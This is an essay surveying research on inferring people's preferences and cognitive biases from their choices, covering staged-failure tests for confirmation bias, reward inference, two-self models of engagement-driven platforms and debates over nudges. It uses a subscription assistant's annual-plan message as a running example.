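Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer knows a person's whole policy, so no further experiment on her behaviour can avoid its conclusion. Researchers who want to measure bias must first assume part of the human model, such as what she wants or how she learns. Her behaviour may still leave the rest ambiguous, and an experiment can sometimes resolve that ambiguity.

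*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who is known to want successes and who learns by Bayes' rule from outcomes as she perceives them. The observer only has to find out whether she perceives them correctly.

### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

Suppose the user repeatedly buys subscriptions through the assistant, choosing either the monthly or the annual plan each time, and each purchase turns out well or badly for her. Each plan has a fixed success rate, which she doesn't know. Before each purchase, she draws a random guess at each plan's rate from her current beliefs and chooses the plan with the higher guess. With this method, called Thompson sampling, she tries both plans while she is unsure and settles on one as she gathers evidence.

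The assistant sees which plans she buys but not how the purchases turn out. Biechy and colleagues think this is realistic, because an AI system usually can't observe how well things went for someone. If it relied on her own account instead, it might reinforce the bias it was looking for.

In their simplest model, the user's bias is fixed. She perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever she already believes. The success rate she experiences is therefore

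apparent rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

Suppose she perceives 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes. If the monthly plan really works out 80% of the time and the annual plan 40%, the monthly plan appears to work out 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78% of the time. The annual plan appears to work out 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54% of the time.

A second, unbiased user might face true rates of 78% and 54%. Biechy and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.3) that if the two users start with the same beliefs and both use Thompson sampling, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of purchases. The proof takes each purchase in turn. At the first purchase, their beliefs are the same, so both have the same probability of choosing any given plan. Whichever plan they choose, they have the same probability of recording a success, so their beliefs change in the same ways with the same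 probabilities. The same argument applies to every later purchase.

An observer who sees only the purchases can therefore do no better than chance at telling which user made them. If the assistant initially assigns a 10% probability to her being the biased one, it should still assign 10% after a million purchases. In simulations with up to 800 choices, several statistical classifiers were right 50% of the time, give or take 0.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was right between 48.8% and 50.7% of the time.

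The bias in this example does little lasting harm. The monthly plan still looks better, though by 24 points instead of 40, so the user only takes longer to settle on it. Biechy and colleagues also simulate a bias that reverses the order, with u at 0.3 and v at 0.8. The monthly plan would then seem to succeed 40% of the time and the annual plan 60%, so she would settle on the worse plan. Her purchases would match those of an unbiased user in a world where the annual plan was better.

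This ambiguity depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. If the company kept records of how purchases turned out, it could rule out the world with rates of 78% and 54%. In the simulations, an observer who saw the outcomes gradually learned which user it was watching. So this ambiguity is milder than the one between preferences and irrationality, because more facts about the world can remove it.

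### Forcing a run of failures

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is not fixed in this way. Biechy and colleagues model a user who always recognises a success, but who is less likely to recognise a failure the more successes she expects. The chance that she recognises a failure is at most

C × (1 − expected success rate)^p

where C and p set the strength of the bias and p is greater than 1. With C at 1 and p at 2, a user who expects an option to succeed half the time recognises at most a quarter of its failures. If she expects it to succeed 90% of the time, she recognises at most one in a hundred.

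Each time a biased user mistakes a failure for a success, she becomes more confident in the option she chose, and so less likely to recognise the next failure. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may stick with an inferior option forever, provided she doesn't start out too optimistic about the alternatives. In one simulation the best option succeeded 80% of the time, yet 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time. After 1,000 choices, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. A single message like "most customers like you choose the annual plan" could start this process by raising a user's initial confidence in that plan.

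An observer can use the same process to expose the bias. It makes the user take the option she favours several times in a row, makes the option fail each time, and then lets her choose freely. If she chooses the same option again, the observer concludes that she is biased. Because the observer knows the option failed every time, it can't explain her choice by supposing that the option does well in her environment.

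In the main simulation, the user's initial belief about the option is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so she expects it to succeed five times in six. After 16 more failures, an unbiased user counts 5 successes in 22 tries and expects a success rate of 23%. She usually leaves, because she expects rates of 33% and 38% from the two alternatives. A biased user who mistook all 16 failures for successes counts 21 successes in 22 and expects a rate of 95%.

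According to Theorem 5.2, a long enough run of staged failures brings the chance of a wrong verdict down to any target δ if the user is so confident and so biased that she would be very unlikely to recognise even one failure in an endless run. (The proof requires an upper bound on that chance to be at most δ/6.) The observer must also know what the user believed when the run began and that she uses Thompson sampling, and the user must take the staged failures for ordinary ones.

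With the starting beliefs in the simulation, p set to 2 and a target error of 10%, the theorem covers only users whose bias is so strong that they at first recognise no more than about one failure in 390. In simulations, the test also worked for users well outside that range. The table shows how long it took to classify users correctly 95% of the time. In the gentler version, the observer never forces a choice and makes the option fail only when the user picks it herself.

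| Failures she recognises at the start | Forced test | Gentler test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,600 | 16 rounds | 27 rounds |
| 1 in 12 | 18 rounds | 34 rounds |
| 1 in 9 | 24 rounds | Not within 600 rounds |

For the most biased users in the table, the theorem's formula guarantees success only after 260 rounds, so it is very conservative. The gentler test takes longer, but unbiased users experience fewer failures, about 10 on average instead of 16, because they stop choosing the option.

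The test can also fail completely. Suppose a user has a fixed bias that makes her miss 10% of successes but never mistake a failure for a success. True rates of 80% and 40% look to her like 72% and 36%, the same rates an unbiased user would see if the true rates were 72% and 36%. Both users see a staged failure as a failure, so they react identically however many failures the observer stages. Biechy and colleagues describe this case in their Remark 5.4.

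The user from the first example, who mistakes 30% of failures for successes, would respond differently from her unbiased counterpart because some of the staged failures would encourage her. Biechy and colleagues leave open which tests would identify such a user. They also don't know whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

Qwen3-4B then received records of users' choices and the staged failures. Its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a user was biased were right at most 68% of the time with the forced test and 55% with the gentler one. Its confidence scores were more informative. At best, they were higher for the biased user in 92% of pairs of one biased and one unbiased user, so the scores reflected the evidence but the verdicts used the wrong cutoff.

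Qwen3-4B also showed some confirmation bias when it played the user. After reading about an option's good track record, it reported up to 35% of failures as successes, though it never reported a success as a failure. This bias is far weaker than the theorem requires. Neither experiment involved people, and Biechy and colleagues say their simulations don't establish that human users behave this way.

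### What the test does to the user

Staging failures misleads users who reason well. Suppose an unbiased user correctly expects an option to succeed five times in six. After 16 staged failures, she expects it to succeed 23% of the time and gives it up, though it suited her. A user biased enough for the theorem to apply keeps choosing the option and is more confident than before.

Leaving this out of a definition of manipulation would be awkward. The staged failures influence the unbiased user through her ability to weigh evidence, so they don't manipulate her if manipulation must bypass reason. But they leave her with a false belief, which is one of the causes listed in Kenton and colleagues' definition. If the company profits from her switch, the test comes close to meeting that definition.

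Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests in which users have consented and can verify the evidence that contradicts their beliefs. With the annual plan, the assistant could use a user's own bills to prove to her that paying monthly would have been cheaper, then see whether she renews.

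Consent makes staged failures harder to interpret. A user who knows that some failures may be fake has good reason to discount them, and the test would count that as bias. Biechy and colleagues also warn that a user who keeps her belief may be right.

### Tasks with known rewards

Researchers can study tasks where they already know what people want, instead of assuming it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them. The network then infers reward functions from new behaviour. This method requires no theory of how people choose, and the behaviour can be arbitrarily irrational, but the new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

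The main experiments used simulated robot arms and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In one experiment the goal was to move an object, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards where the object should go. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, against 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that try to copy the demonstrator scored zero or less.

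Systematic errors did less damage than random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, the network can learn to reverse the error exactly. Chan and colleagues likewise found that some biases make preferences easier to infer, provided the observer has the right model.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the answer, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate possible from the behaviour. If two reward functions produce identical behaviour, the best estimate is their average, weighted by how common each was in training. So the method learns from its training examples which reward function is more likely, but it can't determine which one a particular person has.

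The method also needs many labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task, the score for moving objects fell as low as 0.02. Where labels were missing, the network sometimes predicted high rewards for the wrong situations, and the robot pursued those situations.

Labels are easy to get for a simulated robot, because the programmer writes the reward function. For the annual-plan message, an experimenter could pay volunteers to pick the cheaper plan for an imaginary customer and tell half of them what most similar customers choose. The experimenter knows which plan is cheaper and can therefore count the mistakes that the message causes or prevents. But applying the result to real customers requires assuming that they respond to the message the same way when spending their own money, and that the volunteers wanted only the payment.

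### Users whose mistakes fade

A less demanding assumption is that people make mistakes at first but learn from them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves mathematical results under two versions of this assumption, in a setting where the observer sees only what the learner does.

In the first version, the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then treat her latest choice as the best option. If no single mistake loses more than one unit, the observer's total loss from acting on that guess over any period is at most one unit more than the learner's.

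But the observer can't learn much else. A user who always takes the annual plan may think the monthly plan is worthless, or she may think it is equally good. She makes no mistakes in either case, so the observer can never tell from her choices how much she would lose if the company withdrew the annual plan.

The second version assumes that the user is noisily rational and that her estimates of each plan's value become accurate over time. An observer who knows β can then use her occasional choices against those estimates to infer how close the plans are in value, provided she has tried both.

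Either method will go wrong if her mistakes don't fade. A user with confirmation bias who is stuck on an inferior option loses the same amount on average with every choice, and with either method we would conclude that she prefers it. Biechy and colleagues also say that more observation helps with a learner's early mistakes but not with a lasting bias. The annual-plan message could have a lasting effect too, if the assistant repeats it at every renewal and the user never finds out what the other plan would have cost.

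### Mistaken beliefs or different tastes

Economists face a similar problem when they use people's choices to predict their response to, say, a new tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economists' solutions. Part of the difficulty is that there are more unknowns than the choices can determine. If a person faces two situations with two options in each, her choices provide two numbers, the probability of taking the first option in each situation. Her reward function alone contains four, and the economist may also have to infer her beliefs and patience.

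One common restriction is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match how often those consequences actually occur. Another is an anchor, an option in each situation whose value the economist already knows. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the value of giving up on a story was set at zero. A study of subscriptions might set the value of having no subscription at zero. If the economist also knows how patient people are, they can use the two restrictions together to calculate every remaining reward.

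A wrong anchor is hard to detect because the model still fits the observed choices perfectly. But the inferred rewards will be wrong, and predictions about what people would do if circumstances changed may be wrong too. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two environments, where her actions have sufficiently different consequences, determines her rewards up to a constant. The proof relies on a model of how she chooses in both environments.

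Even if an agent has accurate beliefs and chooses perfectly in one environment, that may not be enough to predict its behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done, but they imply opposite treatment choices for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug.

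An economist can also assume that the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust use professional tennis as an example. If a server wants only to win the game, the directions of his serves reveal how he thinks each direction affects his chances. The economist could then check those beliefs against what actually happens.

Judgements about manipulation depend heavily on whether the economist fixes the beliefs or the rewards. Suppose the company starts sending the annual-plan message to everyone. The message now contains no information about whether the plan suits a particular user, so her belief that it does should stay at 40%. She doesn't know about the change, so she raises her belief to 64% as before and buys. Suppose also that she loses 1 unit if the plan doesn't suit her and gains g units if it does.

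An economist who assumes rational expectations thinks the buyer believed the plan was 40% likely to suit her. Buying would then be sensible only if 0.4 × g is at least 0.6, so he concludes that g is at least 1.5 and that she must like annual plans a lot. At her real belief of 64%, a g of 0.57 would have been enough. If he knew instead that g was 1, he would infer that she thought the plan at least 50% likely to suit her, and see that she was overestimating it. Under rational expectations, he mistakes the effect of her false belief for a strong preference, so the message looks harmless.

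Some methods try to recover both. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who gather information only as far as it is worth the effort. Some observable characteristics affect how much people value the options, and others affect only how much effort attention takes. In the simplest case, an economist can use people's choices to infer this effort and part of what they want, even if their prior beliefs are wrong and the economist doesn't know them. The rest of what they want is harder to determine without knowing those beliefs, but knowing it would let the economist infer the beliefs too.

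Assumptions about random error can also determine what economists can infer. In the experiments discussed in *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), people guess which of two cages someone drew a sample from. A person who always picks the cage she thinks is more likely makes the same choice whether she is 51% or 99% sure, so many different beliefs fit her answers. If she instead makes random errors that follow the logit formula, economists can infer how sure she is from her answers over many trials.

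It can still be hard to tell a biased person from a noisy one. Suppose a correct guess is worth one unit and the two cages start out equally likely. A Bayesian who is 90% sure after seeing a sample and has a β of 1 picks the likelier cage 69% of the time. A person who moves only half as far from her prior after the same sample is 70% sure, and with a β of 2 she also picks it 69% of the time. Under the weighted-average rule, the two pick the likelier cage equally often for every possible sample, because doubling β cancels out halving α. The experimenter has to vary the starting odds to tell them apart.

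Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, raises a similar difficulty. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) find in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the usual restrictions are normally enough to identify it in principle, but that precise estimates are hard to get. The restrictions don't capture well the distinguishing feature of present bias, that people reverse their own earlier preferences.

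### Limited attention

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that people plan well but can't attend to everything. Their main example is a driver who pictures only some of the objects on the road and takes the best route for that picture. She tends to choose the picture that gives the best result after subtracting one point for each object in it. She may also have a bias, such as a habit of ignoring ice because she learned to drive somewhere warm.

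The observer knows the driver's rewards. In a simple grid world, the driver gets 100 points for reaching her destination and loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. On ice she may slip sideways. The observer then looks for the biases that make her driving most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 trips. They recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to picture parked cars even if they have a habit of ignoring them. By the same logic, a subscriber's tendency to overlook a small fee would be easier to detect than a tendency to overlook the price.

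They also used ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They recovered three biases about how other vehicles move from about 12 minutes of driving by each of 215 simulated drivers.

The method also did better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver sees everything. To explain why a simulated driver crossed ice, the ordinary method could give her a bonus for driving on it. Its best fit was noisier than the simulated driver, sometimes missed the destination, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that she had crossed about equally often. This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows any reward function, because the comparison allowed only a few.

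All the drivers in these experiments were simulated and followed the model. The method could fail with a real driver who shifts her attention during the trip, has a bias the researchers didn't list, or wants something they didn't allow for, such as a pleasant view.

Even without these problems, the estimates would measure how far a driver departs from a standard the researchers chose. In this model, a driver who overlooks ice because picturing it isn't worth one point is rational, and one who overlooks it out of habit is biased. In a model where attention took no effort, the first driver would be making a mistake too. Researchers could try to estimate how much effort attention takes her, but that wouldn't settle whether saving effort is a good enough reason to miss something.

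The other methods also start from a standard of correct reasoning. Biechy and colleagues count any departure from Bayesian learning on accurately perceived outcomes as bias, and an experimenter who pays volunteers to find the cheaper plan counts any other choice as a mistake. Measuring bias accurately against either standard doesn't show that the standard is the right account of reason.

Suppose comparing the two plans would save a user $5 on average but take ten minutes, which she values at $6. She skips the comparison and follows the message. If reasoning well means using all available information, she has made a mistake and the assistant has profited from it. If reasoning well means using information only when the expected benefit is worth the time and effort, she has reasoned correctly.

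## The user with two conflicting selves

Suppose a user opens a video app meaning to watch for ten minutes and is still watching an hour later. She may have wanted a short visit when she opened the app, and also wanted each further video when the previous one ended. Most of the models described so far give her a single set of wants and explain her lapses by noise, false beliefs or inattention. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) instead let two selves with different wants share control of her behaviour: an impulsive self (system 1) that reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self (system 2) that thinks ahead and has other things to do.

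The paper compares the platform to a party host. You have just eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and a host who judges by your behaviour will refill it, though you may be hoping that someone takes it away. The paper assumes that the platform only wants to make its users happy, to show that the mistake doesn't require greed. The platform can see how long people stay, but not how much good the visit does them.

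### How the two selves share control

The user watches a stream of items. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking the impulsive self's habits into account.

Her behaviour depends on four numbers:

- p, the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness;
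- q, the chance after each item that her reflective self still has a use for another;
- v, the average value of an item to her reflective self while it is still interested;
- W, the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.

While her reflective self is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to her impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So

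welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If her welfare from a visit would be negative, she never opens the app.

The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish, with v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.5.

| p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She never visits | 0 |

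The platform sees visits get steadily longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the most engaging content gives her zero welfare, so she would be just as well off without the app.

The platform can't detect this from the length of her visits. If p were 0 and q were 0.8, she would also watch five items per visit, but her welfare would be 10 instead of 1.

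Their main theorem is that if the most engaging content is not the best for the reflective self, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second case can happen without any impulsive self, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p at 0, raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 while lowering v from 3 to 1.5 doubles her visit to four items and halves her welfare to 2.

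Moreish content can be good for her if it is also more valuable. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises v from 3 to 4, her welfare rises from 4 to 5. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves her nearly as well as possible.

### Swapping the selves

"Welfare" here means the reflective self's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they side with the long-run self, "viewing system 2's preferences as the 'actual' preferences of the individual". *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly warns that algorithms trained on clicks and views learn people's reactive rather than reflective behaviour.

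To test how much depends on this choice, we can treat the impulsive self as the real one and keep the user's behaviour the same. In the model, items also have a value to the impulsive self, but her behaviour depends only on whether that value is positive. Suppose each item that appeals to the impulsive self is worth 1 to it and every other item is worth 0. The impulsive self's average gain is then p times the number of items she watches.

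Now suppose the platform adds break reminders. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness and low value that does little to satisfy the user's appetite for content. If breaks replace one item in five, have no moreishness or value, and never satisfy her appetite, a feed with p = 0.75 becomes one with p = 0.6, q = 0.6 and v = 2.4.

| Design | Items per visit | Reflective self's gain | Impulsive self's gain |
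|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed (p = 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Moreish feed (p = 0.75) | 5 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Moreish feed with breaks | 4, including breaks | 2 | 2.4 |

If the reflective self is the real one, the moreish feed exploits the user, because it uses her impulses to cut her welfare from 4 to 1. The breaks undo some of the damage. If the impulsive self is the real one, the moreish feed gives her what she wants, and the breaks exploit her. They cut her gain from 3.75 to 2.4 by interrupting her long enough for the reflective self to take over. For each design, she watches the same items and leaves at the same moment, whichever self is treated as the real one.

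In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel consider a person who plans one thing and then does another. Some would trust her plan, because she made it away from the temptation. Others would trust what she does in the moment, arguing that people over-intellectualise a reward beforehand and properly appreciate it only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that her choices alone can't show which view is right.

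The two selves aren't perfectly symmetrical, though, because the impulsive self considers only the current item and has no preference about how the evening should go. If you think a person's real wants must include some view of her future, you have a reason to reject the swap. But that is a normative assumption, and the model would predict the same behaviour without it.

### Two selves and the annual plan

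The annual-plan message fits this model if some users respond to it on impulse. Suppose that 63 of every 100 users take the annual plan on impulse when they see the message. The other 37 leave the decision to their reflective selves, which choose the annual plan 27% of the time, as before. That adds 10 users, for a total of 73. Of the 63 who acted on impulse, 17 would have chosen the annual plan anyway, so the message changed the choices of 46.

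If the reflective self is treated as the real one, the assistant exploited those 46 users. If the other self is treated as real, the assistant freed them from a self that worries too much about contracts, and a notice with the text "take a day to compare the plans" would be exploitative.

The same figures would appear if nobody acted on impulse and the message persuaded some users' reflective selves. The company could try to tell which explanation is right by making users wait a day before confirming. If the share fell back to 27%, that would suggest that impulse was responsible, whereas if it stayed at 73%, the message had probably persuaded them on reflection. This test would not settle which self's choice should count.

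### What it takes to steer an algorithm

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who tries to train an algorithm to serve her reflective self. That self decides whether to start on each recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she continues. The algorithm is designed to keep her going for as long as possible, and it infers what kind of user she is from which recommendations she accepts or refuses.

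A user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a recommendation of calm music is worth 1 to her and a recommendation of the singer is worth 0.8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. So many other users want the singer that the algorithm recommends those songs unless it has evidence against them. To get calm music, she has to refuse the singer, which means she gives up 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on each later recommendation.

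Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only if her planning horizon is longer than

value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

Here that is 1/0.2, or five recommendations. If the singer were worth 0.9 to her, it would be ten. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm achieves its objective of long sessions.

A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If each press lowers her payoff by 0.1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. She presses it whenever the singer comes up, and can still accept the singer almost half the time. In this example, the button would not help if pressing it lowered her payoff by 0.4 or more.

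Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. In the model, the reflective self is "fully rational", and a longer session benefits the algorithm but does not in itself benefit the user. If she really wanted long sessions with the singer, the algorithm would have been serving her well from the start, and her refusals would be the problem.

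The model also includes a judgement about patience. A user with a short horizon is doing the best she can by her own discounted values, but Shirali measures her regret by adding up her rewards without any discount. Her impatience therefore counts as a loss, even though it belongs to the model's rational self.

### Is there a rational self inside?

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a common way of working out what people really want, which is to ask what a person would have chosen if she had made no errors of reasoning and treat the answer as her true preference. The three economists argue that this method presupposes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's mistakes, but nobody offers a psychological explanation of how the agent inside comes to be rational.

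In a thought experiment, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much nicer the cake would taste. But this may not settle which is better for him overall, and if it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. So removing all of Joe's errors might not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

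Infante and colleagues don't think it helps to identify the inner agent with system 2, which is deliberate thinking. According to the psychological theory that the term comes from, deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and largely supports it. There is no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

Kleinberg and colleagues can answer part of this. They say they use the names only "for evocativeness" and don't rely on the names' other psychological connotations. Their model might predict visits well even if nothing in the brain corresponds to the two selves. But the model's reflective self has stable values and correctly foresees its own lapses, and they offer no psychological account of how it does so.

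An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, discussed by Infante and colleagues, casts doubt on whether the reflective self has stable values. Workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks were to be delivered at the same time of day. The reflective self should be the one choosing a week ahead, but the choice seems to have depended on how hungry people were when they made it.

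The objection is weaker in some cases. Infante and colleagues grant that a two-self model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They also accept that a household makes a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy. If the annual and monthly plans differed only in what a user ends up paying, choosing the more expensive one would be the same kind of mistake. But the annual plan also commits her for a year and saves her from thinking about renewals, and people can reasonably differ about what those things are worth.

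They suggest that economists could instead fit a model with consistent preferences to people's inconsistent choices for practical purposes, without claiming that people had those preferences all along. A platform could use the two-self model this way to decide where to put breaks, but it would then have no grounds for telling a user that its feed had overridden her actual preferences.

*The econ within or the econ above* replies that one can avoid the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine which of the two selves to favour, because the user could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either her plans or her impulses.

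### Judging only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without looking for true preferences. They treat option A as better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when both are available. If her choice changes with the time of day or the layout of the screen, they leave A and B unranked. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that their criterion ranks more options than any other criterion that never overrules a choice.

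Suppose the annual-plan message puts nobody off the annual plan. Then 27 of every 100 users choose the annual plan with or without the message, and another 27 choose the monthly plan either way. By the criterion, the plan each of these users chooses is better for them. The remaining 46 choose the annual plan only when they see the message, so the criterion ranks neither plan above the other for them.

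This avoids favouring either self, but it makes the criterion a poor test for manipulation. If a message gets a user to choose the annual plan, that is now one of her choices, so the criterion can't rank the monthly plan above it. A more effective message increases the number of users for whom the criterion can't rank the two plans.

The criterion also depends on what the message does, because Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options partly by the information she has. If the message tells her something about how well the annual plan would suit her, she faces a different choice after reading it, so her two choices don't conflict. They do conflict if the message only changes how the plans look to her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may make this distinction differently.

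To rank more options, they suggest ignoring choices that people make while misunderstanding what is on offer. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. This doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car, because they failed to notice the traffic coming from the right. Similarly, if a user buys the annual plan because she wrongly thinks she can cancel at any time, we can ignore that choice. That leaves only her choice of the monthly plan, so we can rank the monthly plan higher. If she had turned the annual plan down because she misread its price, we would ignore her choice of the monthly plan instead.

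### Regret, plans and paying for restraint

People often say they regret the time they spend online, and Kleinberg and colleagues show how a platform could use this. In the moreish feed, the user wants to watch two items and ends up watching five. If a survey revealed this three-item gap, the platform could work out that p is 0.75, which it couldn't learn from the length of her visits. So regret can be good evidence that a conflict exists and of its size. It is weaker evidence about which self is right, because the self that answers the survey is presumably the reflective one.

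Reported happiness is a little more independent, since a person reporting her mood isn't judging her own plans. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. These people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This supports the reflective self for those people, but Infante and colleagues warn that people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

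Stated plans have the problem that the snack experiment revealed. A plan that a user repeats when she is hungry, when she is tired and when she is rested deserves more weight than one she states once. If she says on several days that she wants to pay monthly, then takes the annual plan within seconds of reading the message, it is reasonable to suspect that the message caught her off guard.

Some users restrain themselves, for example by adding breaks to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more users do this as a platform becomes more engaging, the platform can infer that it is gaining engagement at their expense. Paying for restraint would also put a minimum price on the conflict, since a user who pays $5 a month for an app blocker presumably expects to lose at least that much without it.

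Bernheim and Rangel explain why even a choice to restrain oneself in advance can't decide between the selves. The person has to make that choice away from the temptation, so it comes from only one of the selves. Treating it as decisive assumes that this self should win, and asking her whether it should be decisive raises the same question again. People can also commit themselves against restraint. A user might buy the annual plan so that her thrifty self can't cancel the service every time a renewal comes up.

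They do find one argument that favours early plans. If we consider only choices that settle a person's whole future spending at once, the best plan by their criterion is the one she would make at the beginning. But this is because her later selves can't choose what she has already spent, so their choices give no evidence of how they feel about it.

Evidence that one self has the facts wrong is more persuasive, because it doesn't rely on the other self's opinion. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user meets cues associated with the drug. Choices made around those cues therefore rest on faulty predictions, which is a reason to trust the user's other choices instead. For the annual-plan message, the company could ask buyers what the plan costs and when they can cancel. If those who bought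 on impulse get the answers wrong, the company has good reason to discount their choice. If they get them right, the company has found no mistake that would settle the disagreement between their two selves.

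## Whether heuristics count as reasoning

In the two-self model, a user who takes the annual plan within seconds of reading the message has acted on impulse. But she may have used a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding from only a few of the relevant facts. Examples include doing what most similar people do, keeping the option that is already selected (the default), and preferring an option described in favourable words. If such rules are a form of reasoning, a message that works through them doesn't bypass reason.

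Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with nudges, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice appears, without removing options or significantly altering the price. For example, a company nudges its customers when it preselects the annual plan. Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* gives a common description, in which nudging typically steers people without giving them reasons and sometimes works by triggering a bias.

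The argument that nudges bypass reason has two premises. One is that reasoning means responding to considerations that bear on the choice. The other is that people using heuristics respond to things that don't, such as an option's place on a list. The second premise is easier to attack, because an option's popularity or its place on a list may be evidence of how good it is.

The annual-plan message may not be a nudge. *Beyond Discrete Choices* includes the "social proof heuristic" (following other people) among the biases and rules of thumb that nudges use. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, thinks that just giving people information, such as how many others pay their taxes, is closer to persuasion. But the message may work through a heuristic whether we call it a nudge or persuasion.

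### Unspoken recommendations

In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) argues that heuristics count as reasoning. He counts a mechanism as a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, whether or not the person notices it at work. He also holds that nudges usually supply reasons. People who set out options tend to highlight the ones they think are good, so a default or a prominent position works as an unspoken recommendation, and following recommendations is often rational.

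One of Levy's examples resembles the annual-plan message. In an experiment, 54% of lung specialists who read about a patient ordered a CT scan. When the researchers said that another doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence too.

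People also rely more on heuristics when they are tired or busy. It makes sense to give more weight to advice when you are temporarily worse at judging something for yourself, so this doesn't necessarily mean that heuristics are a substitute for thinking.

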